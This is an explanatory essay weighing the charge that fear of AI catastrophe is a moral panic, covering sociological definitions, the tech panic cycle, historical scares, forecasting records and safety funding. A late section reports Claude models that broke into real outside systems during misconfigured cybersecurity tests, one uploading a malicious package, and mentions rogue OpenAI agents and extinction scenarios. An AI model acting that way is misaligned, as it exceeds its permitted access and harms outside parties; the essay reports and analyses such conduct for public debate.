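# The charge that fear of AI catastrophe is a moral panic

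## What does it mean to call fear of AI catastrophe a panic?

Existential risk from AI, or x-risk, is the possibility that artificial intelligence will drive humanity extinct or permanently strip it of most of its control over its own future. Most people who worry about this picture a machine that becomes more capable than its makers and pursues a goal they never intended, harming people as a side effect rather than out of hatred. Some critics think the worry itself needs explaining. They call it a moral panic, or a tech panic, by which they mean the latest in a series of public scares over things like novels, jazz, comic books and film that later generations find faintly embarrassing.

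The idea of AI catastrophe is decades old, but two open letters brought it to the general public in 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published a call for AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, for at least six months. If the labs would not stop, the signatories wanted governments to make them. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a statement of twenty-two words. Its signatories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center kept the statement short because, as Columbia Journalism Review explained, the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it, and because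 Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, thought a list of thirty interventions would dilute the message.

A signature on one of these letters is weaker evidence of fear than it looks. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024), a primer hostile to both letters, cites Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec's interviews with early signatories of the pause letter. Most interviewees did not expect the apocalypse described in parts of the letter, and one, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, disagreed with almost every line. The primer fairly uses these interviews to discount the letter, but they also make the signatories poor evidence of mass hysteria among experts.

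### The accusers

Three people have done the most to press the charge. One is Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. According to ITIF's *Artificial Intelligence* page, it advocates policies that speed up the development of information technology and, above all, its adoption. In November 2026 it was urging Congress to put innovation ahead of restrictions on AI. Castro and Patrick Grady wrote the 2023 paper that describes a four-stage cycle of tech panics.

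The best-known statement of the charge that fear of AI catastrophe is a moral panic is Marc Andreessen's essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June 2023 on the website of his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz. The firm, which he co-founded, invests in AI companies and stands to lose money if governments slow them down. Andreessen wrote the essay with lawmakers in mind. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, quotes him as saying that a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington.

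Nirit Weiss-Blatt is a communication researcher and a former research fellow at the University of Southern California. Her website also lists years of work in technology journalism and public relations, and since September 2023 she has run a newsletter called "AI Panic". Her stake is smaller than Andreessen's and of a different kind, since her newsletter and a planned book depend on the panic being worth writing about. She wrote the 2024 primer with Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technologies.

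Some people who don't want lighter regulation are also suspicious of the warnings. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, would agree with Andreessen on very little else, but she responded to the twenty-two-word statement by comparing AI executives to Scooby-Doo villains who shout about a monster to distract from what they are up to. She wants more attention to the harms AI does now.

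### What sociologists mean by a moral panic

The term "moral panic" comes from Cohen's (1972) *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, a study of scuffles between two British youth subcultures, the Mods and the Rockers, in English seaside towns in the 1960s. Newspapers turned what the Open University's *Media and moral panics* calls "rather banal events" into sensational news. Cohen used the episode to describe a general process. A condition, episode, person or group "emerges to become defined as a threat to societal values and interests". The mass media portray it in stereotypes. Editors, bishops and politicians take up positions against it, and accredited experts announce what is wrong and what to do. Then the condition disappears, sinks from view, or gets worse and becomes more visible. Cohen called the people cast as the threat "folk devils".

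By Cohen's definition, a moral panic can end with the problem getting worse. People tend to leave this out when they use the term in argument.

The usual checklist comes from the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda, who first published it in 1994. It has five items:

- Concern: some conduct or event makes people markedly more anxious. When Leah Betts, an eighteen-year-old from a respectable English family, died after taking an ecstasy tablet in 1995, newspapers were still telling parents months later that their child could be next.
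- Hostility: the public turns on a set of culprits. In the satanic abuse scares, the culprits were day-care workers, whom accusers charged with torturing and murdering children in rituals.
- Consensus: people broadly agree that the threat is real and serious. Over the Mods and Rockers, the British establishment spoke more or less with one voice.
- Disproportionality: the alarm outruns the threat. Methamphetamine is a harmful drug, but news reports claimed that merely trying it brought "instant addiction".
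- Volatility: the alarm flares up suddenly and can die just as fast. One newspaper editor called the Mods and Rockers incidents "without parallel in English history", and about five years later the public had all but forgotten both groups.

Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, thinks this list leaves out two things that Cohen considered central: moral soul-searching and the conviction that the bad behavior is a symptom of a wider decline. People express that conviction by saying "it's not just this". Without these two elements, it is hard to see what makes a scare moral.

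In his 2002 introduction to the third edition, Cohen held that the alarms over mad cow disease and foot-and-mouth disease were not *moral* panics, because people treated those risks as mainly technical. He added that this distinction would fail only if people came to see risk analysis as primarily a moral matter. Fear of losing control of a machine looks much closer to the alarm over mad cow disease than to the one over the Mods and Rockers. It also lacks a convenient villain. Cohen thought a successful panic needs a soft target with little power, which the heads of the largest AI companies are not. He argued that the racist murder of the Black teenager Stephen Lawrence in 1993 never set off a full panic because attention shifted to the police, who were too powerful to serve as folk devils.

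Still, some of the rhetoric about AI has a moral element. The 2024 primer quotes the columnist Peggy Noonan, who wrote that developing AI is "biting the apple" and that the people behind it want, perhaps unconsciously, to be God. Cohen would have recognized this kind of moral language. The strict sociological concept therefore fits some of the rhetoric, but it fits the core worry rather badly.

### Technopanic, a looser word

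Thierer (2013), in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, prefers the term "technopanic", which he defines as an intense public, political and academic response to the emergence or use of media or technologies, "especially by the young". He treats it as a variant of moral panic in which people fear the technology itself. He finds a standard argument behind technopanics, the appeal to fear: something is frightening, it will happen if you do A, so you should not do A. His examples include violent video games, online predators and the "digital Pearl Harbor" that cybersecurity officials used to predict.

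In his account, threat inflation turns an appeal to fear into a technopanic. He borrows the idea from two foreign policy scholars, Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall, who define it as an attempt by elites to stir up more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify.

Eleven years later, Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quoted Thierer's definition in their primer but left out the words about the young. They more or less had to, since fear of extinction isn't about what teenagers do with chatbots. But the shortened definition is very broad. Read literally, it makes any intense reaction to a technology a technopanic, even one the technology deserves. The idea that the reaction is excessive has to come from either the word "panic" or the claim of threat inflation.

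The primer lists several signs of the technopanic mentality in a piece of writing: quasi-religious talk of godlike powers and end times; repeated allusions to *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, followed by sympathy for violence or uprisings against the machine; calls for sweeping intervention, up to global government control; and silence about the downsides of all this. Its most striking example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the most pessimistic of the well-known doomers (the critics' label for people who think AI catastrophe likely), whose 2023 essay in *Time* called for a willingness to destroy rogue data centers by airstrike. The list is useful for spotting bad writing, but none of the signs measures danger. If a technology really did threaten everyone alive, an honest writer would probably call for sweeping intervention too,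 and might well mention the end of the world.

### A panic can be about something real

The scholars who developed the concept use "moral panic" to describe a reaction, which leaves open whether the danger is real. Cohen wrote in 2002 that calling something a moral panic does not imply that the thing does not exist. In *Moral Panics*, Goode and Ben-Yehuda (2009) distinguish scares over imaginary threats, such as alien abduction, from excessive alarm over real ones, such as methamphetamine.

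People who call the fear a panic also concede that the label does not show the fear to be unfounded. Andreessen grants in the a16z essay that a moral panic does not mean "there is nothing to be concerned about", though he goes on to call such panics inherently irrational. He argues separately that AI will not kill everyone because it is mathematics and code, is not alive, and so cannot want anything. That argument does not depend on whether the fear is a panic. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley say early in their primer that calling the response a technopanic "does not mean that the underlying technologies are harmless", and that many critics of AI have argued levelheadedly.

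Tyler Austin Harper, a literary scholar who writes on the history of ideas about human extinction, made a related argument in *The New York Times* in January 2024. He describes recurring waves of fear about extinction as "extinction panics" and compares the present one to a similar wave in the 1920s. He calls them panics mostly because of their fatalism, the conviction that humanity is too flawed to save itself, and does not conclude that the dangers are made up.

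People use the label "moral panic" to end conversations. Garland observes that calling something a mere moral panic has become a familiar move in public debate, a handy way of refusing to be carried away, and that the term is almost always used by people outside the panic. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is one exception. He wrote in February 2023 that "we need to panic about AI", arguing that only panic and outrage lead to collective action. Cohen might have sympathized with the tactic, if not the cause, since he admitted to wanting to encourage something like moral panics about atrocities that the public preferred to ignore.

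### Three claims in one charge

If "panic" does not mean "false alarm", people who make the charge need other grounds for it. They rely on three different claims, often in the same paragraph.

One version of the charge argues from history that past scares over new technologies came to nothing, so this one probably will too. Testing that argument would require a full list of past alarms, including the justified ones, and some reason to think that AI belongs on it. A list of only failed alarms proves nothing, because the justified ones have already been left out. The accusers also disagree about whether the fear of AI resembles earlier fears. Andreessen presents it as the reaction that every important technology provokes. The 2024 primer calls the backlash against AI unprecedented, and notes that in all the years of anger at Facebook nobody blamed Mark Zuckerberg for wiping out humanity. If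 the present fear is unlike earlier ones, their record is weaker evidence about whether it is justified.

Another claim is that people sound the alarm about AI because doing so is profitable or because wealthy donors pay them. Sociologists' accounts of moral panic allow for such motives. According to an EBSCO reference entry, Goode and Ben-Yehuda describe three ways panics spread: interest groups push them, elites engineer them, or they rise from the grassroots. Some panics are staged. Garland cites research on record producers who tried hard to provoke a moral panic about ecstasy at raves because it was free publicity for acid house. Grant records would help test the claim about AI, as would evidence of who gains from the rules proposed by those sounding the alarm and whether people with nothing to gain give the same warnings.

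In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Weiss-Blatt tells reporters to ask who is warning, what frameworks shaped the warning and who pays for the work. Those are good questions, and they apply just as well to a venture capitalist or a think tank, but the answers cannot show that a warning is wrong. Weiss-Blatt also dismisses the doom scenarios as "riddled with holes" without identifying any, then moves on to who promoted them. Andreessen eagerly impugns motives too, but he says outright that doing so is not sufficient and that the arguments need an answer on their merits.

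The remaining claim, that the reaction is out of proportion to the danger, is the only one of the three that is part of the definition of a panic. History and motive are reasons to suspect disproportion, but a fear could follow the pattern of earlier scares, and be publicized with a billionaire's money, and still be roughly proportionate to the danger.

Disproportion is also the hardest to show. Cohen imagines a country in which about 200 people a year make fake asylum claims; anyone who says that bogus asylum seekers are flooding it is plainly exaggerating. There is no such count for human extinction. Garland notes that arguments about proportion tend to get stuck because they are often about a potential threat rather than actual conduct, and AI catastrophe is a very clear case of this. Andreessen criticizes the worriers on this point, asking what their testable hypothesis is and how anyone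 would know that the danger zone was near. The demand is reasonable, but a critic who cannot measure the danger also cannot show that the reaction exceeds it. Partial evidence could come from how AI systems behave in tests and in use, what informed people estimate and why, and how large the reaction has been in laws, spending and public fear.

Examining the evidence sometimes overturns a diagnosis of moral panic. The historian Philip Jenkins had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were overblown when he set out to write a book debunking the alarm about child pornography on the internet. His libertarian politics also inclined him to doubt the alarm. But Garland recounts that when Jenkins examined the problem, he concluded that it was real, substantial and neglected.

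## Does the history of technology scares show that this one is empty?

The argument from history requires only a list of old scares that now look silly, not any knowledge of AI. People still make it. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary published on 13 November by the libertarian Cato Institute, Schlott (2026) called history a "helpful guide" to times that feel unprecedented. The most developed version of the argument comes from Castro's think tank.

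### The tech panic cycle

Castro and his colleague Alan McQuinn first built the model to explain fears about privacy. ITIF's *The Privacy Panic Cycle* (2015) argues that privacy advocates make exaggerated claims about a new technology, the news media spread those claims to politicians and the public, and a frenzy follows, until people learn to like the product and move on. ITIF's *When Should We Hit the Panic Button on Privacy Concerns?* (2015) traces the pattern from the Kodak camera of 1888 to commercial drones. Castro's slide presentation *The Sky is Not Falling* (2015) gave the stages their current names.

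In May 2023 Grady and Castro, in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, widened the model to cover technology in general and applied it to systems such as ChatGPT. The cycle has four stages:

1. Trusting Beginnings: only inventors and specialists know the technology, so fear is low. Then alarmists notice it and, since they can't yet point to any misuse, warn of imaginary harms.
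2. Rising Panic: politicians repeat the fears in hearings and draft laws, older industries join in because they feel threatened, and journalists compete for the most outlandish story. The stage ends at the "height of hysteria".
3. Deflating Fears: the public tries the technology, likes it, and sees that many of the fears will not come true. Scandals and new features still cause "micropanics".
4. Moving On: people ridicule the old fears, sometimes including the people who first raised them, and the alarmists find something newer to worry about.

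Grady and Castro placed generative AI in the second stage, a little short of the peak. Their evidence is three earlier cases: printed books, recorded sound and film.

Recorded sound shows how the model works. In 1878, a year after Edison invented the phonograph, *The New York Times* warned that nobody would dare speak freely at home again, and suggested hanging him. Fear grew once some artists could live off records alone. The composer John Philip Sousa predicted that singing would no longer be a fine accomplishment. Newspapers of the 1920s blamed jazz for suicide and murder, and a Heidelberg physician blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. Grady and Castro add that this scare accompanied and fueled a race panic about Black music. In 1930 the American musicians' union asked federal regulators to limit the playing of records on the radio, but failed. In 1942 it banned its members from recording.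 By then records filled 55.9 percent of the music time on American radio, and 73 percent of Americans polled wanted legal action against the union. The union agreed to phase out the ban in return for royalties.

Much of this is as silly as Grady and Castro say, but not all of it. Sound film ended the job of accompanying silent films, whatever it did for musicians overall. Even Grady and Castro think Sousa had a legitimate complaint about companies copying composers' work. The union got its royalties, which suggests it had a real grievance about money.

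The panic over recorded sound also lasted more than sixty years, which is a problem for Grady and Castro's advice that policymakers "hit pause" on any new law aimed directly at generative AI until the cycle reaches its last stage. If this panic lasts as long, counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, policymakers would have to wait until the 2080s.

A deeper problem with the advice is that the cycle tracks only public fear, which can fade because the danger was imaginary, because somebody dealt with it, or because people got used to the damage. Nobody can tell from the level of fear which of these is happening, or be sure that a panic has reached its last stage until it is over. This hardly matters for records and films, since a legislature that waits too long can correct the mistake later. But waiting for the public to calm down is a poor safety test for a technology that might cause irreversible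 harm.

Grady and Castro acknowledge that past fears may have concerned real risks, which "society and markets often adapted to mitigate". Regulation is one way societies adapt. Their worry about bad law is still reasonable. Britain's film censors, for example, went from two rules in 1913 to seven by 1926, and they banned the gangster film *The Public Enemy*.

By 2026 the think tank was giving much the same advice to hold off, but its reason was now that people had expected too much too soon, where in 2023 it had been that they were too frightened. ITIF's summary of an article by its founder, Robert Atkinson, relies on the "hype cycle", in which inflated expectations give way to disillusionment and then to steady usefulness. Atkinson expects a few hiccups followed by robust growth, and warns against premature taxes and overregulation. The summary covers a possible AI bubble and job losses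 but doesn't mention extinction.

### Did people really think trains would end the world?

Andreessen goes further in the a16z essay, claiming that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has sparked a panic in which people believed it would "destroy the world, or society, or both". He cites Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old scare stories.

That sentence depends heavily on the words "or society". Victorian newspapers did claim that bicycles drove people insane, and critics did blame novels for suicides, but those were fears of harm to some people, not of human extinction.

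For his Palladium article *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor, who is also skeptical of AI doom, looked for earlier fears of a technological apocalypse. He found none among the public before the end of the First World War, even in the decades when trains and electric light were transforming city life. The closest match was Victorian intellectuals' worry that coal would run out, which the public barely noticed.

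Landau-Taylor therefore bases the historical argument on better cases, things that people really did expect to end civilization. Between the world wars they feared bombing from the air. Then they feared nuclear war, first for the blast, then for the fallout and later for "nuclear winter". In 1968 the zoologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation within the following decade, and fears about pollution, exhausted resources and global warming followed. In Landau-Taylor's account, intellectuals first show that some catastrophe is possible in principle. Popularizers then drop the caveats and say it will happen soon. After twenty or thirty years the public loses interest, without anyone having refuted the idea.

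This is the best version of the argument from history, and it ought to make people suspicious of anyone who confidently says the end is a few years away. But several of the cases don't show that the fear was empty. No nuclear war has happened since 1945, so the forecasts of what a large one would do are untested. Pollution eased partly because, as Landau-Taylor says, most wealthy countries made industry clean up in the 1970s. Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, warned Parliament in 1932 that bombing would wipe out European civilization in the next war. Bombing did burn cities in that war, as he predicted, though European civilization survived.

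Landau-Taylor ends by advising readers to judge each predicted apocalypse on its technical merits, because technology's power to destroy grows over time. That is sensible advice, and it means that the history of technology scares cannot by itself show that this fear is empty.

### Choosing the list chooses the answer

Forecasters judge a new case against a set of past cases, called its reference class. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put AI in a class with electricity and the internet, and reject treating it as something like a separate species. People who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, think a separate species is the right comparison. Counting past cases won't settle this disagreement, because each side has to decide what AI is before it can choose which cases to count.

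An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice matters. It uses Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating the chance of an event from its track record. If the event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule estimates the chance that it happens next time as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The rule assumes that the trials are alike and that, before the first trial, every possible chance was equally plausible.

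Suppose that a critic lists 20 technology scares, none of which ended in disaster. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of disasters and two to the number of cases, puts the chance that the next one ends in disaster at 1/22, or about 4.5 percent. If somebody adds four technologies that people feared and that did do serious harm, the record becomes 4 disasters in 24 cases, and the estimate rises to 5/26, or about 19 percent, even though nothing about AI has changed.

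Those figures are for serious harm. The method doesn't work for extinction, because anyone compiling a list will find zero past human extinctions, however large the risks were. Adding the four harmful technologies therefore lowers the estimate from 1/22 to 1/26, as though surviving asbestos were evidence that the next technology is safe. Someone who thinks that AI has no precedent has an empty list, for which the rule gives 1/2, but that is only the rule's starting assumption. None of these numbers is an estimate of the danger from AI, though even the critic's own 4.5 percent would be horrifying if it were the chance of everyone dying.

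### Many "false alarms" were real

Real lists of foolish scares need checking too. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that various authors had cited as government overreaction to a health or environmental risk. They classed only four as genuine false alarms, cases where regulators had acted and later science gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the suspected risk was not there.

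| Finding | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

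Critics of regulation had picked most of these cases to show that people overreact, and nearly a third turned out to be real dangers. However, Hansen and Tickner's count of four false alarms is too low here. It leaves out the baseless scare over the MMR vaccine, which led fewer British parents to vaccinate their children, because no government restricted the vaccine. Adding all eleven alarms on which regulators never acted would raise the total to 15 of 88, but that would be too generous to the critics, since the eleven include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

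Hansen and Tickner favor precaution and play down the harm false alarms do, but their own account of the 1976 swine flu scare shows that acting on a false alarm can kill people. The United States vaccinated 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. By mid-December, health officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was more common among the vaccinated than the unvaccinated.

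The study covers areas such as chemicals, food and medicine, so it offers no base rate for AI. But it shows that a scare's inclusion on a list of embarrassing panics is weak evidence that it was a panic.

### Have the AI worriers cried wolf?

A narrower version of the historical argument is about the people now warning of AI catastrophe. If they have already predicted several catastrophes that didn't happen, there is less reason to believe them about the next one.

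The accusation has some basis. Grady and Castro note that Yudkowsky once predicted that the Singularity, which they describe as superhuman machines ending humanity, would come by 2021. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock as saying that the doomers' predictions have been wrong "nearly without exception". Some safety groups also damaged their credibility by demanding strict controls on models no more powerful than ones the public was already using without disaster.

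Safety advocates reply that their critics rarely cite a specific prediction of catastrophe that has failed, and usually cite demands for regulation instead. The 2023 pause letter set no date for a disaster, and asking for precautions is not the same as predicting one. Critics also often cite GPT-2, which OpenAI held back in 2019 over concerns about misinformation and similar misuse, not extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said in 2023 that he expected machines smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, a forecast that can't be proved wrong before 2043.

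Advocates also point to what experts said during earlier scares. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, in case it made a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Physicists who had studied the question agreed that it was safe. AI researchers have offered no such collective reassurance, and some of the most eminent are worried. This makes the collider a poor precedent, though the worried researchers may still be wrong.

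Some of these replies are a little too convenient, because a forecaster who never gives a date can't be wrong about the timing. Landau-Taylor observes that Yudkowsky now makes a point of not giving dates. Other worriers do give them, and the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman thinks their record is excellent. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) compares Daniel Kokotajlo, a former philosophy student who became an AI forecaster, with Ed Zitron, a writer who regards AI as a bubble. In 2021 Kokotajlo correctly predicted that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and carry out tasks on their own, and that hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots regularly. Zitron declared in 2024 that generative AI was a dead end that had already peaked. The engineer Dan Luu checked 26 of Zitron's predictions and found that all but one were wrong.

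The comparison is entertaining but selective, since it matches one of the best forecasters on one side with one of the worst on the other. More importantly, the successful forecasts are about what AI can do. Andreessen wouldn't dispute those, since he thinks AI may be the most important thing that civilization has ever created. He disagrees with the worriers about whether a very capable AI would hurt anyone, and Kokotajlo's record is much weaker evidence on that question. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates the direction in which AI is heading from the speed and scale of the change, and argues that nobody can dismiss the believers in imminent superintelligence as charlatans. The forecasting record supports that argument, so anyone who dismissed the worriers because their claims about capabilities sounded crazy should probably reconsider.

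### Could anything prove the fear wrong?

In November 2025, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) gave a fuller version of Andreessen's complaint that the fear is untestable. Their *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and they open by saying that people keep telling them their work will destroy the world.

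Barnett and his co-authors ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about today's weaker systems. They don't demand to see a murderous superintelligence before believing in one, which would be unreasonable. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives an AI strange desires that its makers cannot foresee, much as evolution gave humans a taste for ice cream. Barnett and his co-authors answer that evolution can shape an animal only through its genes, which contain nothing that the animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, the standard method of training AI, directly adjusts all of the network's internal numbers. Barnett's group thinks training is therefore more like raising a child than like evolution, and that its results are easier to predict.

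The main disagreement is about what a chatbot's good behavior proves. Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers train chatbots to seem friendly, so friendliness is weak evidence of what a chatbot would do with real power. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everybody, but it would be odd to think so without specific evidence.

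The analogy works well against the idea that today's chatbots are secretly plotting murder, but less well for future systems. People trust the coworker because they have known many coworkers who could have poisoned someone and didn't, but nobody has any experience of machines that could overpower humanity. A reader who replied to the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum added that some failures might not appear until systems are very capable, so their absence now is weak evidence.

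If an AI's good behavior never counts against the theory, its bad behavior shouldn't count much in the theory's favor. This is a problem for the worriers, since Yudkowsky and Soares do cite bad behavior as support. But a prediction can't be both unfalsifiable and already proved wrong, so any critic who makes both Mock's complaint and Andreessen's has to say which predictions each complaint is about.

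Some of the predictions are testable. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 with Kokotajlo as lead author, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI speeds up AI research and ends up killing most of humanity in 2030. Its early steps can be checked against events, and so far they haven't failed. Bregman reports that, on one tally, the world is five months ahead of the scenario. He cites an investigation in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI itself accounted for roughly 80 percent of the speedup. In this respect, at least, AI differs from earlier technologies in the tech panic cycle, such as the phonograph, which didn't help to design their successors.

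### The 2023 claims in 2026

Several of the critics' 2023 claims about the nature of AI now look wrong. Grady and Castro wrote that language models merely "parrot data they have been exposed to", and that ChatGPT had not learned the rules of chemistry but was repeating what people had written about it. In October 2026 OpenAI published more than 700 papers with solutions to hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Nobody had written those proofs before, so a model could not have produced them by repeating its training data.

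Andreessen called the idea of AI deciding to kill people a "category error", since code that people own and control is no more going to come alive than a toaster is. But the worry doesn't require AI to be alive, just as a chess program doesn't have to be alive to take your queen. The worry is that a system will pursue an objective by means its owners never wanted, and software can do that without feeling anything.

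By September 2026 there were real cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examined four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

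A toaster doesn't behave as the AI did in these incidents, and Andreessen's assurance that people control AI failed in practice, even though people had also set the hacking exercise and botched the setup. The incidents fit the worriers' view that AI could cause harm as a side effect of pursuing a goal. They fit Barnett and his co-authors' view about equally well, since those critics expect future risks to resemble faults that developers can already see and correct.

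The four incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of them, and the models were carrying out an assigned exercise in the wrong place, not resisting anyone. To kill everyone, an AI would have to keep defeating people who were trying hard to stop it. The incidents did not test whether a model could do that, or would try.

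## Is the alarm bought or staged?

Andreessen explains the alarm about AI with an economists' model called Baptists and Bootleggers. The name comes from Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists sincerely believed that drink ruined lives, and they made a respectable case for the ban. Bootleggers, who sold illegal liquor, profited from the ban because it closed down their lawful competitors. They didn't have to conspire with the Baptists to benefit from their support for the law.

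In the a16z essay, Andreessen argues that the Bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but he says the big banks co-opted the law and grew much larger. He thinks the same is happening with AI, where sincere worriers demand rules and the Bootleggers get a cartel that is safe from competition.

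This could well happen. But it could happen even if AI is extremely dangerous, since Andreessen says Bootleggers use the Baptists as cover even when the Baptists are right. The model helps predict who will profit from a law, but not whether anyone needs it.

He then stretches the model to cover people who work on AI safety for a living. He writes that anyone who receives a salary or grant "to foster AI panic" is probably a Bootlegger, and that professional risk researchers are "paid to be doomers". But a researcher on a safety grant doesn't fit the model, because a Bootlegger profits from the rule. The researcher profits from other people's concern, whether or not any rule passes, and a rule that solved the problem might end the grant. Wanting to keep a job is a real source of bias, but almost every expert has it, including cancer researchers, who are paid to worry about cancer.

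### The cult charge

Andreessen also calls the movement an apocalypse cult. He quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a fundamental transformation of society is coming, and adds AI to it in square brackets. The transformation becomes "the arrival of AI", and the dramatic events, which millenarians believe are the only way to change the world, become AI bans and airstrikes on data centers.

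Some of this fits, but the brackets would fit many movements that expect enormous change. They would fit Andreessen's essay fairly well, since he predicts that AI will transform nearly everything for the better and calls developing it a "moral obligation" to our children.

The fringe of the movement provides better evidence. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, complains that a new documentary presented doomers as sober experts without telling viewers how extreme their proposals were. One of these doomers, Connor Leahy, has argued for a 20-year pause in AI development. Weiss-Blatt had earlier written about Stop AI, a small protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to the group, one of its cofounders renounced nonviolence in November 2025 and assaulted another member, who feared that the cofounder might get a weapon and use it on AI company employees.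 The group expelled him and warned the police, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices.

Weiss-Blatt is right to find this alarming. But she also reports that Stop AI, unlike much of the movement, has no wealthy backers. It is a loose collection of volunteers, and when asked about its finances, the group replied on Twitter that it was poor. The group that best fits the cult charge is therefore a bad example of donor-funded alarm.

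### Following the money

Donors do pay for some of the alarm. Weiss-Blatt reports that the Future of Life Institute gave $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology, whose co-founder Tristan Harris features prominently in the documentary. The grant was for policy work and "messaging cohesion" among people concerned about existential risk, rather than for disinterested research.

She has also tried to add up all the money behind the movement. Her first estimate, in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, was half a billion dollars since 2014, mostly from Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. She worked from funders' websites and public donation databases, and left out spending on present-day problems such as privacy and disinformation. A year later her estimate was $1.6 billion, including a $665 million cryptocurrency donation to the Future of Life Institute that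 she had missed the first time.

Open Philanthropy's grants account for about $780 million of the larger total. More than half of the increase over the first estimate comes from adding the cryptocurrency donation, so spending on the alarm did not necessarily triple in a year. The institute received $665 million, but it has not necessarily spent that money on warnings.

A grand total also can't show how much of the money pays for persuasion, though some of it plainly does. By Weiss-Blatt's count, Open Philanthropy gave about $4.3 million to Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that discussed with the foundation how to lead viewers into an "intellectual rabbit hole". It gave $7.5 million to Kurzgesagt, a much bigger channel that makes science videos on many subjects. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that the foundation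 is the largest donor to the Tarbell Center, which runs journalism fellowships. TWiST Ticker's *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex* summarizes a *Washington Post* investigation of safety groups, including the Future of Life Institute, that work with influencers to spread warnings about superintelligence.

Other grants pay for technical work. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a breach involving OpenAI's rogue agents, runs on a $36 million grant. That is about three times what the two YouTube channels received together. Smaller grants on Open Philanthropy's list include $1,557,000 for running costs at Timaeus, a research group, and $461,069 for an organization that runs a fellowship in European technology policy.

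These examples show that $1.6 billion is a poor measure of how much anyone has spent on frightening people, though they don't give a reliable split between research and advocacy. A researcher who works out how a model broke into another company's systems may frighten people, but only because of what the model did.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, used the funding estimates to make a much bigger claim. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaires close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. Roytburg credits the phrase to Sacks and the research behind it to Weiss-Blatt, who at that point estimated the funding at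 more than $1 billion.

Sacks cited a poll in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States, and he attributed the gap to "propaganda money". But the two countries differ in many other ways that could explain the gap. To support his claim, Sacks would need to show that distrust grew where and when effective altruist donors spent their money, which a single comparison between two countries can't show.

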